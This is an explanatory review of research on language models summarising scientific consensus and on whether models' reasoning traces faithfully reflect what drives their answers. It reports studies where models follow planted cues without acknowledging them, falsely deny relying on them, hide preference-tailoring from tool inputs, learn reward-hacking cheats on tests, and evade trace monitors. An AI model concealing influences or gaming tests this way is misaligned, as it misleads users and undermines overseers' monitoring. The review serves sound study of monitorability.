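Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. The well-established explanation for ordinary metals such as lead is that vibrations of the atoms bind the electrons into pairs. This explanation fails for materials that superconduct at much higher temperatures, such as the copper compounds called cuprates. Physicists have argued about the mechanism in cuprates since the late 1980s.

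Cheng, He and colleagues (June 2026) used a model to extract the positions in the debate over the mechanisms of superconductivity in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*. They collected 179,538 papers on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth of each year, which left about 17,900. Software clustered the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the clusters into nine candidate mechanisms. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, prompted with about 25 examples prepared by experts, then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 ("not relevant") to 5 ("fully supportive"). The model gave 5,446 papers a score above zero for at least one mechanism.

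Three mechanisms of superconductivity received the most support. Two depend on magnetic fluctuations or on strong repulsion between electrons, and the third is the conventional one, atomic vibrations. Support varied greatly between families of materials. Cuprates made up the largest share of the literature, so a single total for all materials would have made the debate about cuprates look like a debate about superconductivity in general. The results also show that the conventional explanation lost its early dominance after cuprates were discovered.

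Cheng and colleagues tested the scores on 50 randomly chosen papers by rewording the prompts and abstracts, changing the amount of randomness and substituting other models. The ranking of the mechanisms stayed much the same, and changing the model caused most of the disagreement. Only about 30% of papers in the full collection scored above zero, so perhaps 15 of the 50 had any position to extract. The substitute models all came from OpenAI, so they may share tendencies. Cheng and colleagues' main evidence that the scores were accurate as well as stable is that the broad patterns fit what physicists already believe.

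A more basic problem is that the scoring scale has no negative numbers, so a paper that refutes a mechanism can score no lower than one that never mentions it. The resulting map shows support but not opposition, and a mechanism could score well even if many papers had argued against it.

Cheng and colleagues' weighting also calls for caution. They multiplied each score by the paper's citation count and by a factor that fell by 5% for each year of a technique's age. Other things being equal, a paper whose technique was 20 years older than another's would count about 37% as much. With these weights, support in pure elements shifted from atomic vibrations to other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues think the weighting may reveal emerging reinterpretations. But elements such as lead are textbook cases of the conventional explanation, atomic vibrations, so the shift seems more likely to reflect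 a problem with the weights.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not fully distinguish findings from authors' interpretations, or supporting citations from critical ones. They add that it cannot settle the dispute and that even they found complete agreement hard to reach.

The other attempt, also from June 2026, concerns predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will sense and passes on only the errors. In *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature*, Nejat, Maier and colleagues (2026) had ten models score 31 papers. They first wrote a glossary of 36 factors under three hypotheses: that the brain suppresses its response to expected input, that errors travel forward from lower to higher brain areas, and that these processes occur throughout the cortex.

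The models scored every paper on two kinds of surprise. One is a sudden change, such as a different note after several identical ones. The other is a break in a longer pattern, such as a group of identical notes after several groups whose last note differed from the rest. The scores ran from −1, for contradiction, to +1, for support. A model gave 0 if a study had examined that kind of surprise and found nothing either way, and left the score blank if the study had not examined it. It also had to cite the section, figure or table behind each score. These rules separate studies that found contradicting evidence from studies that did not examine the question, which the scale for superconductors could not do.

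On average, the papers supported all three hypotheses, but their support was weaker for breaks in a longer pattern. Support for errors that travel forward fell most, by 0.158. The papers' scores were also about three times as dispersed for the longer patterns. Nejat and colleagues measured dispersion by plotting each paper's three scores as a point, finding the smallest ellipsoid that enclosed all the points and dividing its volume by the number of papers. The models agreed with one another far more closely than they would have if the scores had been randomly shuffled.

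A 2025 study by Westerberg, Xiong and others was far from the other papers on the map, especially on the longer patterns. The 31 papers came largely from a set that Westerberg's group had chosen to represent predictive coding, and the three hypotheses also followed that group's reasoning. A study that disputes a theory will naturally be an outlier among papers chosen to represent it, so the map can't show how many neuroscientists doubt the theory.

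The collection also mixed experiments with theoretical papers, reviews and computer models. Three of the papers closest to the centre of the map were theoretical or modelling work, and a paper that proposes a hypothesis is not independent evidence for it. The statistical tests were also weak because they compared scores from each combination of model and paper, and ten models' scores for one paper are not equivalent to results from ten studies. Nejat and colleagues recommend that future analyses account for this nesting. They also warn that 31 papers do not cover the field and that a different glossary could change the map.

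### False balance

A map can also mislead by showing two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one, an error known as false balance. When the McGill writer asked eight systems about the benefits of homeopathy for respiratory infections, most answered well, but ChatGPT set out the views of homeopaths and of mainstream science and left the user to choose between them. Even if it described both views accurately, this was false balance, because there is no good evidence that homeopathy works.

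When a model groups papers by position under two headings, it tends to write a similar amount under each, especially if the prompt asks for "both sides". The reader may then mistake equal space for equal evidence.

Giving each position space in proportion to its number of papers doesn't solve the problem. Seven of the nine supplement trials would still take up most of the summary, and a single well-designed study that contradicts 30 others would get a sentence at most. The published literature can also be lopsided. Much of the criticism of ear acupuncture, for example, appears in magazines, blogs and podcasts, because few scientists who find the idea implausible run trials of it. A tool that searches only journals will mostly find work by enthusiasts, and Consensus's answer to the McGill writer was that the treatment had some health benefits.

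The space and the wording have to follow the strength of the evidence instead, and the map has to give the reasons for its judgement. For the supplement, a short entry could read as follows:

> Seven small trials found a large benefit, but two large trials, with 92% of all participants, found none. The large trials are the better guide unless the small ones used a different dose or treated different patients. The reason for the difference is unknown. Searching trial registries for unpublished small trials would help explain it.

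## Experiments that change the question

The woman with the eight supplement trials could discover that her wording had determined the answer only by asking again with different wording. Researchers do this with thousands of questions, asking each one once as it stands and once with a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model answers B without the cue and C with it, the cue probably changed the answer. The researchers then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the professor.

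This design is useful because the researchers know that the cue they added is one cause of the answer, so they can tell when the trace leaves it out. They don't know the other causes, so a trace that mentions the cue may still omit something else.

### Counting acknowledgements

Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic used this design in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They counted only the questions on which the model's answer changed from another option to the cued one. If there are S such questions and the trace acknowledges the cue on A of them, the raw acknowledgement rate is A / S.

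A model's answers vary from run to run, so some of these moves would have happened without the cue, and in those cases the trace has nothing to acknowledge. Chen and colleagues estimated how many from the moves in other directions. Let p be the share of questions on which the model moved to the cued option, q the share on which it moved to a different uncued option, and n the number of options. A model that drops its first answer by chance can land on the cued option or on any of n − 2 others. If all are equally likely, it lands on the cued option by chance on q / (n − 2) of the questions. The share of moves that the cue really caused is then

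α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p)

and the corrected acknowledgement rate is (A / S) / α, capped at 1.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and without the cue it never picks the option the cue will point to. With the cue, it moves to the cued option on 250 questions and to one of the other two options on 100. It acknowledges the cue in 60 of the 250 traces, so the raw rate is 60 / 250, or 24%. Here p is 0.25 and q is 0.10, so chance accounts for 0.10 / 2 = 0.05 of the questions, or 50 of the 250 moves. The other 200 moves are attributed to the cue, so α is 200 / 250 = 0.8 and the corrected rate is 60 / 200, or 30%.

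The correction assumes that chance moves are spread evenly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, doubted this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 difficult science questions with no cue. The model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. A model that has ruled out two options and is unsure between the others will often move to the right one without a cue. If the cue also points there, the correction misses many of the chance moves. If the example had 100 chance moves instead of 50, the rate would be 40%.

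Researchers can avoid most of this problem by choosing questions carefully. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without a cue, then adds a cue to a wrong answer that the model is unlikely to give by chance.

But whether a cue is right or wrong may itself affect the result. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A helpful hint may let the model see why the answer is right, and the trace can then present that argument without mentioning the hint.

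The count also omits every question on which the answer stayed the same. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67–76% of cases, and many of the models didn't mention the cue then either. Not mentioning it is less worrying here, because a cue that the model considered and rejected did not determine the answer.

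A model can get a high faithfulness score without writing better explanations. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) describes a wrapper program that removes a cue the explanation does not credit, then has the model answer again. A deterministic model returns to its original answer, and the case drops out of the count. Only cases with acknowledged cues remain, so the raw rate is 100% by construction. Users still benefit because the answers no longer depend on unmentioned cues.

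### What the traces leave out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), before developers had released reasoning models. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). Models then chose (A) more often on new questions, but their explanations gave other reasons for the choice. Cues of this kind cut accuracy by as much as 36%.

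Reasoning models did better on the same kind of test. In *Inference-Time-Compute*, an early comparison, a reasoning version of Google's Gemini mentioned the cue in 54% of the cases where it had switched to the cued answer, compared with 14% for an ordinary version.

Chen and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with six kinds of cue. Some seemed harmless, such as the professor's opinion or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were more concerning, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer. Anthropic reports that, on average across all six kinds, Claude mentioned the cue 25% of the time and R1 39%. For the more concerning cues, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

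The traces that left out the cue were on average longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models also tended to acknowledge the cue less often on harder questions.

In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models in settings that rewarded them for following cues to wrong answers. The models learned to follow the cues in over 99% of cases, but in most of the settings they acknowledged this in their traces less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, the question is which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. A cue points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the cue. Because training rewarded following the cue unusually strongly and gave the model no reason to mention it, the 2% figure shows how low the rate can go rather than what users should normally expect.

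Anthropic acknowledges that its tests used multiple-choice quizzes and only two companies' models, and that the questions may have been too easy for the models to have to rely on written reasoning. A model has little need to write out its reasoning when it can copy an answer from the prompt.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 questions. The six cues were modelled on those of Chen and colleagues, and all pointed to wrong answers. In 10,276 cases, the model changed its answer to the cued one. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, classified 69.7% of the traces from these cases as acknowledging the cue. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge the cue more often. Young did not correct for answers that changed by chance, and a correction would raise the rates somewhat.

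For DeepSeek-R1, the rate was 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that the cues were more explicit, the hosted model may have changed since the earlier test, and the judge may have defined acknowledgement more broadly. The cue about a leaked answer key, for example, told the model outright to use the information. These explanations are plausible, but they mean that neither figure is a fixed property of R1.

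### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement

With 10,276 traces, another model usually decides whether each one acknowledges the cue. Young scored the same cases in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 looked for traces that depended on the cue to reach the answer. In the second, a pipeline searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and passed a trace to a panel of three models only if it found none. The pipeline's overall acknowledgement rate was 82.6%, about 13 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4's.

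The difference was much larger for some cues, as Young's results for the five that added text to the prompt show.

| Cue | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer hidden in metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Answer the grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

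The professor's opinion is among the cues that models acknowledge least by the judge's scores, but it is the one they acknowledge most by the pipeline's. This is likely because many traces repeat the professor's view and then argue for the answer as if the argument had decided it. The phrase search counts such a trace as an acknowledgement, but a judge that checks for dependence on the cue may not.

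The ranking of models changed too. Qwen3.5-27B came first on the pipeline's scores, with 98.9%, and seventh on the judge's, with 68.3%. Young had no human labels to show which method was more accurate. Anyone claiming that one model is more candid than another therefore needs to specify who or what scored the traces and what counted as candid.

### What reaches the user

Most users see only the answer or a summary of the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the traces and final answers of the same 12 models separately for cue-related keywords. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, the keywords appeared in the trace but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

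OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was the extreme case, with the keywords in 93% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. About 80% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers contained them.

Some of these keywords are ordinary words. Those for the cue about an earlier answer included "consistent", so a trace that called an option consistent with the evidence would count as acknowledging the cue. A trace of thousands of words also has far more chances to match by accident than a short answer. The true gap between trace and answer is therefore probably smaller than the measured one.

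Young describes the models as suppressing acknowledgement of the cue, but the prompt asked them to select exactly one answer, so they may have left it out only to be brief. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the cue. The omission matters more in a summary of research, because readers expect a summary to give the reasons.

### Omission and denial

Zaman and Srivastava tested their view that a trace which omits a cue may be merely incomplete. They gave models more chances to mention the cue. For each question, they generated 128 responses and kept the n in which the model moved to the cued answer. If c of those traces mention the cue, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen traces mentions it is

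faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With a professor's opinion as the cue, Google's small Gemma model reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16. Two small Llama models stayed below 0.5. When the cue was metadata or a pattern of black squares beside the answers, extra attempts made little difference for any of the three. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that the model can often report the professor's influence but happens to leave it out, whereas the other cues may influence it in ways that it can't report.

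This shows that a missing mention isn't always a fixed inability, but the measure is easy to satisfy because it requires only one mention in 16 traces. If a model mentioned the cue in only 13% of its traces on every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. Someone who read a single trace would still see no mention of the cue 87% of the time. We would also expect a flat curve for metadata if models almost never mentioned it, so the difference between the curves is weaker evidence for two kinds of omission than it seems.

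Their other experiment tests whether a cue can influence the answer through a trace that doesn't mention it. They ran the model with and without the cue to get two traces, then paired each prompt with the other's trace. Suppose the cued option has a probability of 0.10 with the plain question and the plain trace. If adding the cue to the question but keeping the plain trace raises this to 0.40, the direct effect is 0.30. If the plain question with the trace written under the cue gives 0.35 instead, the indirect effect, which works through the trace, is 0.25.

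These numbers are invented. The real indirect effects of the professor's opinion were above zero in all three small models. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares. So the traces often affected the answer, rather than just being added after the model had settled on one.

The woman with the supplement trials might not find this reassuring. Her wording could lead the model to write a one-sided argument, which could then lead it to answer "yes". The trace would have contributed to the answer, but she would not know that asking the opposite question would have produced the opposite argument.

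The scoring in this study was also weak. Zaman and Srivastava's judge model agreed with their own labels 80% of the time. But by their reading, only 36% of the traces it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it identified only 31% of the traces that mentioned the cue. Their conclusions held when they repeated some of their analyses using only traces that contained none of the cue's words.

*Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026) extends the design of Chen and colleagues by asking models directly about unusual content in the prompt. Models denied relying on the cues, even when the instructions allowed it, but comparisons with and without the cues showed that they had an effect. These denials were therefore false rather than just incomplete.

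The word "lie" implies that the model could tell what had influenced it, which this evidence doesn't show. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers also denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice, and many presumably believed what they said. A false denial is just as misleading to the user when it is sincere.

### Cues that take work to use

All of these cues are easy to use, because the model can take the answer straight from the prompt. METR tested whether traces are more informative when using the cue requires reasoning. It selected mathematics problems that had whole-number answers and that a model had failed in all ten attempts. It then included clues to the answers, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

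Some of METR's 131 clues stated the answer, while others required the model to work it out. In one, an exchange of emails about a donkey eating pasta, the model had to solve a small brainteaser about the pasta and add 4.

METR examined 21,272 reasoning traces from cases where models couldn't use the clue without writing out their reasoning. Only three traces plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how the model had worked it out, and those three may have been mislabelled.

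This result depends on a relaxed standard. METR accepts a trace if it contains every major step in working out the clue, even if it never mentions the clue. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and a trace passes if it multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7, even though it attributes the instructions to a dream. On the stricter standard, which requires the trace to mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The steps of a hard calculation nearly always appeared in the trace, but the trace could still omit or misstate where the calculation came from.

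METR also had to use an unnatural prompt that pressed the models to use the clues, because without it Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time.

METR then gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the problem, the trace and the answer but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. o3 correctly identified 99.3% of the cases with a clue and 96.2% of those without. It did nearly as well with clues that took no work to use, probably because the problems were too hard for the models, which could copy an answer but not write a convincing derivation of it. METR also notes that the traces without clues came from easier problems, so the two groups are not quite comparable.

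According to METR, simple influences on a model's answer may still be undetectable in its reasoning trace, such as a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If someone asks a leading question about a supplement, the model could give the answer they want without the trace showing why.

These objections narrow the main finding but don't overturn it. A cue that is easy to use can change a model's answer without appearing in the trace, and this happened at least some of the time in every reasoning model that Chen and colleagues or Young tested. How often it happens depends on the cue's wording, whether the cue points to a right answer, and who scores the trace. DeepSeek-R1's published rates of 39% and 74.8% show how much results can differ between two versions of a similar test. When a task requires several steps of reasoning, those steps usually appear in the trace, so a trace is better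 evidence about a calculation than about a preference.

### Cues that arrive through tools

A research assistant built on a language model reads search results, saved notes and emails as well as the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acknowledge influences from these sources. Their 5,100 test cases, called FACE-Eval, ask for a judgement on matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The influence, or cue, is information about the user's preference, for example that the user is liberal or conservative.

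The cue appears in either the user's message or the result of a tool call, with the same wording in both cases. It either summarises the user's preference explicitly or provides raw material, such as browsing history, from which the model has to infer it. A judge model then checks whether the answer takes the user's side and whether the trace includes a decision to tailor it. This is stricter than checking for a mention, because the user's politics may appear in a trace with no statement that they affected the answer.

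All 15 open-weight models acknowledged tailoring less often when the cue came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. They also acknowledged it less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was explicit. With explicit and inferred cues combined, the acknowledgement rate was lower for the tool than for the user's message by between 8 percentage points (GLM 5.2) and 77 (OLMo 3.1-32B).

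The second figure sounds alarming, but OLMo seldom followed cues that came through tools, so it had few opportunities to conceal them. Gema and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of all cued answers that follow the preference without acknowledging it:

unacknowledged share = share that follow the cue × (1 − acknowledgement rate)

If 60% of answers follow the cue and the traces acknowledge it in 40% of those, then 36% of all answers (0.6 × 0.6) follow the cue without acknowledgement. This share was also higher for tools in all 15 models, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

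Some of the answers that matched the preference in a cue may have been coincidences. Each question had two sides, and in each of the four conditions, between 43% and 58% of the answers took the side in the cue. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had not taken a side when asked without a cue, which removes many coincidences but not all. If cues from tools were less persuasive, more of the matching answers would be coincidences, with no influence to acknowledge, and the acknowledgement rate would fall for that reason alone. The consistency across 15 models is good evidence that acknowledgement rates differ between the two sources, but weaker evidence that concealed influence explains the whole difference.

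A second judge model, GPT-5.6-Luna, gave every model a higher acknowledgement rate but reproduced the main findings. The comparisons therefore seem more reliable than the rates, as with Young's results.

As a remedy, Gema and colleagues told models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and to state how each one shaped the answer. The gap between how often models acknowledged preferences from tools and those in the user's message narrowed in seven models and widened in four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mostly because the models acknowledged preferences in the user's message less often, rather than those from tools more often. Telling models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by 7 points at most, and sometimes widened it.

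GPT-5.6-Luna also tried to identify which answers followed a preference. With the trace, it scored between 0.71 and 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Compared with using only the conversation and the answer, the trace raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and by no clear amount when the cue came through a tool. METR's detector had a much easier job, because a model that copies the answer to a hard mathematics problem usually can't produce a proper derivation. A model can write a sensible argument for either side of a policy question, and the argument gives little indication of why the model chose that side. Disputed science is closer to the policy question, although FACE-Eval tested users' preferences, not conflicting studies.

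### Questions that cannot both have the answer yes

A planted cue, such as a Stanford professor's opinion, gives researchers a known cause, but ordinary prompts rarely contain one. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting cues. In separate sessions, they asked models pairs of questions of the form "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?", which can't both be correctly answered yes.

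A model that is only mistaken about the rivers should still answer yes to one question and no to the other. If it keeps answering yes to both, something besides its information about the rivers is influencing it, perhaps a tendency to agree with the question. Yet each trace looks like an ordinary comparison of lengths. The researchers can't identify the hidden influence as they could with a planted cue, but they can infer that the stated comparison doesn't fully explain the answers.

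A single contradictory pair proves little, because a model may recall different lengths on different occasions. Arcuschin and colleagues asked each question several times and looked for a consistent bias. They found one in about 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and in 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a reasoning trace first. These rates are far lower than those in the cue experiments, but they measure how often answers to ordinary questions show any sign of being influenced. The cue experiments include only answers that a cue has already changed, and measure how often the explanation omits the cue.

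Length is also a fact that a capable model may know well, so the wording has little room to affect the answer. Whether a supplement works is less clear-cut when the trials conflict. In Yun and colleagues' paired questions about medical treatments, some answers disagreed even when the wording stayed the same. So if the woman asked the model one positive question and one negative one, a contradiction might be due to chance. She would need to ask each version several times and compare how often the model answered that the supplement works.

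## Experiments that edit the written reasoning

Cue experiments change the question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the change. Researchers can also keep the question the same and edit the reasoning, by removing a step or making one false. If the model uses its written reasoning to produce the answer, these edits should often change the answer. If the answer stays the same after every edit, the model may have reached it some other way.

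In the supplement calculation, researchers could stop the model after it writes that 36 out of 120 is 30%, change the 30% to 20%, and let it finish. A model that relies on its written reasoning would subtract 20 from 40 and answer 5, while one that ignores it would still answer 10. This method needs no planted cue, so it works on ordinary questions.

### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four edits to test for three ways a trace can be unfaithful. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on eight collections of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 traces per question, averaging four sentences each.

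In the first edit, the researchers cut the trace short. They kept none of it, then one sentence, then two, and asked the model for its answer each time. If the model already gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not determine it. The model's answer with no trace differed from its answer with the full trace more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

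The second edit tests for the same problem by having another model rewrite one sentence of the trace so that it is wrong. The tested model then continues from there. In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The false sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. This shows that it was using the trace. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model writes the rest of the trace itself and may correct the mistake. The results mostly matched those of the first edit, with answers changing most often in algebra and least often in easy science.

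The third edit paraphrases the trace. The model might be using a code hidden in the trace's choice of words, which a human reader would miss. If so, rewording the trace should destroy the code and lower the model's accuracy. A second model, which could not see the question, reworded the beginning of each trace, and accuracy stayed about the same.

The last edit replaces the trace with a row of dots. Each extra token gives the network another round of computation, so a trace might help only because it is long, while the computation that produces the answer does not appear in the text. If so, dots should also help, but they did not raise accuracy on any task, and long rows of dots lowered it slightly on two tasks.

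A trace can change answers without improving them. On a set of logic questions, cutting the trace changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra, but accuracy was 42% without a trace and 43% with one. Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. In a separate experiment with sums, larger models changed their answers less, and all models changed their answers less on easier sums. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies less on its trace when it can answer without it.

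These results come from a 2023 model that wrote a few sentences of reasoning, whereas reasoning models now write thousands of tokens. The questions would also be easier for current models, so the same test would probably show that they rely less on their written reasoning. The edits are still used, and the experiments on splitting questions into sub-questions used the first two to measure faithfulness.

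*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) uses the simplest of these experiments, comparing the model's answer after reasoning with its answer without any. On 100 school maths problems, the two answers differed 54% of the time for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. With five reasoning traces per problem instead of one, Claude's figure rose to 89%. Each trace went through the same test, so collecting more of them should hardly have changed the average, and something other than faithfulness probably affected the figures.

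### Deleting one sentence at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models by removing single sentences. They asked each model to reason step by step, split its response into sentences, and pasted all but one of them into a new prompt with the original question. The necessity of the steps is the share of deletions that change the answer. They also pasted in each sentence by itself, and the sufficiency is the share of sentences that bring back the original answer alone. The overall score is

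necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

Suppose a trace has six sentences. If deleting any one of two sentences changes the answer, and only one sentence is enough by itself to produce the answer, the score is 2/6 × 5/6, or about 0.28.

| Model | Film reviews: necessity | Film reviews: sufficiency | Maths: necessity | Maths: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
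| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

For the film reviews, the model had to say whether a review was positive or negative. Basu and Chakraborty describe reasoning with low scores, such as GPT-5.4's, as "decorative" and reasoning with high scores, such as o4-mini's, as genuine. They attribute the difference to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The evidence for that explanation is partly circular, because they inferred from the behaviour of Grok-4's reasoning mode that it lacked such training. Its developer has not disclosed how it trained the model.

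The figures for o4-mini are also hard to believe. Each test prompt included the whole review, so the model could have judged it afresh. Random guessing would match the original answer about half the time, but o4-mini matched it only 1.6% of the time when given one sentence. The software may have failed to read many of o4-mini's replies and counted them as changed answers. A similar problem occurred in the study's news-topic task, where Claude's necessity fell from 73% to 3.5% after Basu and Chakraborty corrected the program that extracted the answers.

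OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the raw reasoning traces of their hosted models, so the deletions affected only the reasoning in the visible response. These results help show whether users can rely on the explanation they see, but they provide little evidence about the hidden reasoning.

One of the smaller experiments is more relevant to disputed evidence. Basu and Chakraborty wrote 100 reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story, and 100 with a single clear signal. In the three models that had scored low on ordinary tasks, deleting a sentence of the reasoning changed the answer 28–35% of the time for the conflicting reviews, compared with 3–18% for the clear ones. Individual sentences seem to matter more when the evidence points both ways. However, a scientific dispute involves far more than two considerations, and many of them overlap.

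### An answer that survives every deletion

Suppose a model writes this trace for the supplement calculation:

1. On the supplement, 60 of 150 people improved, which is 40%.
2. On the placebo, 36 of 120 people improved, which is 30%.
3. The difference is 10 percentage points.
4. So one more person improves for every 10 who take it.

Without sentence 1 or 2, sentence 3 still gives the difference. Without sentence 3, the model can subtract 30 from 40. Without sentence 4, it can divide 100 by 10. The model answers 10 whichever sentence is missing, so the necessity is zero.

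The model may have had the answer before it wrote the trace, and not used the trace to reach it. Or it may have used the trace but been able to recover whatever was missing from the other sentences or from the question, which contains all four numbers. A person who lost one line of this working would recover it too, and nobody would conclude that they hadn't used the working.

A larger edit can help separate the two readings. The researchers could change sentence 2 to 20% and sentence 3 to 20 points, then delete sentence 4. If the model answers 5, it used the trace. If it answers 10, it may have ignored the trace, or checked the altered figures against the question and found them wrong.

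Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out the second reading with a short calculation, but they mistake a maximum for a minimum. They reason that if a model has k independent routes to the answer, deleting one step can disrupt at most one route, so necessity can be at most 1/k. GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on film reviews would then require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. In fact, the inequality means that k is at most 1,000, so it could be 2. Two complete routes are enough for an answer to survive the deletion of any one step, and the review in the prompt already supplies one.

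Basu and Chakraborty also identify a middle category, which they call scaffolding, where writing a trace helps but no particular sentence matters. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the maths problems when told to answer directly and 96% with step-by-step reasoning, yet only 1.4% of deletions changed its answer. We would expect this from a model that needs to write out its working and can repair a gap in it. However, the size of the gain is doubtful. Kimi also scored 3% when it had to label film reviews directly, where guessing would get about half right. When they tried stricter instructions about the format, the score fell to zero, which suggests that Kimi was still failing to give a usable answer rather than choosing the wrong one.

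### Separating the two paths

Deletion can't settle the matter while the question stays in view. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* therefore treats the route through the trace and the direct route as separate things to measure. With P for the prompt, C for the trace and A for the answer, a faithful trace has to meet three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who has only the trace can predict the answer.
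- **Completeness:** I(P; A | C) is close to zero. Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost nothing to a prediction of the answer.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

None of these guarantees the others. The four-sentence trace above is sufficient, because it ends in the answer, but it may not be necessary.

To measure the two routes, the researchers alter the network's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier tokens when it computes a new one. One mask stops the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt, and another stops them from attending to the trace. Suppose the model gives "10" a probability of 0.95 normally, 0.90 with the prompt blocked and 0.20 with the trace blocked. The measure of change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical:

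direct effect = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)) ≈ 0.02

necessity = D(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)) ≈ 1.34

In this invented example, which groups all answers other than 10 together, the answer depends far more on the written reasoning than on the prompt.

The mask does not separate the routes completely. The model had already read the prompt when it processed the trace, so its activations for the trace's tokens can carry information about the prompt that the words do not, and the answer can still draw on those activations. To avoid this when measuring sufficiency, the study gives the text of the trace to a different model.

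*Faithfulness as Information Flow* tested its measures on two open-weight models, using questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and a DeepSeek model in 54.3%, as rated by judge models. The mask-based measure of necessity ranked the two models in the wrong order. The study then relied mainly on gradients, which estimate how strongly the answer would respond to a tiny change in each token of the prompt or trace. These ranked the models correctly, but that is weak evidence, since a useless measure would do so half the time.

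The study also tested ways to train models to depend more on their traces. In the most consistent method, CoT Gradient, the rewards stay the same, but only the trace's tokens contribute directly to the model's updates during training. In one task, a small Gemma model had to fix faulty programs and was rewarded when they passed a visible set of tests. Under both ordinary training and CoT Gradient, it learned to cheat by listing the test inputs with their expected outputs. After ordinary training, the trace described a normal bug fix and the list appeared only in the answer, whereas after CoT Gradient the list usually appeared in the trace too.

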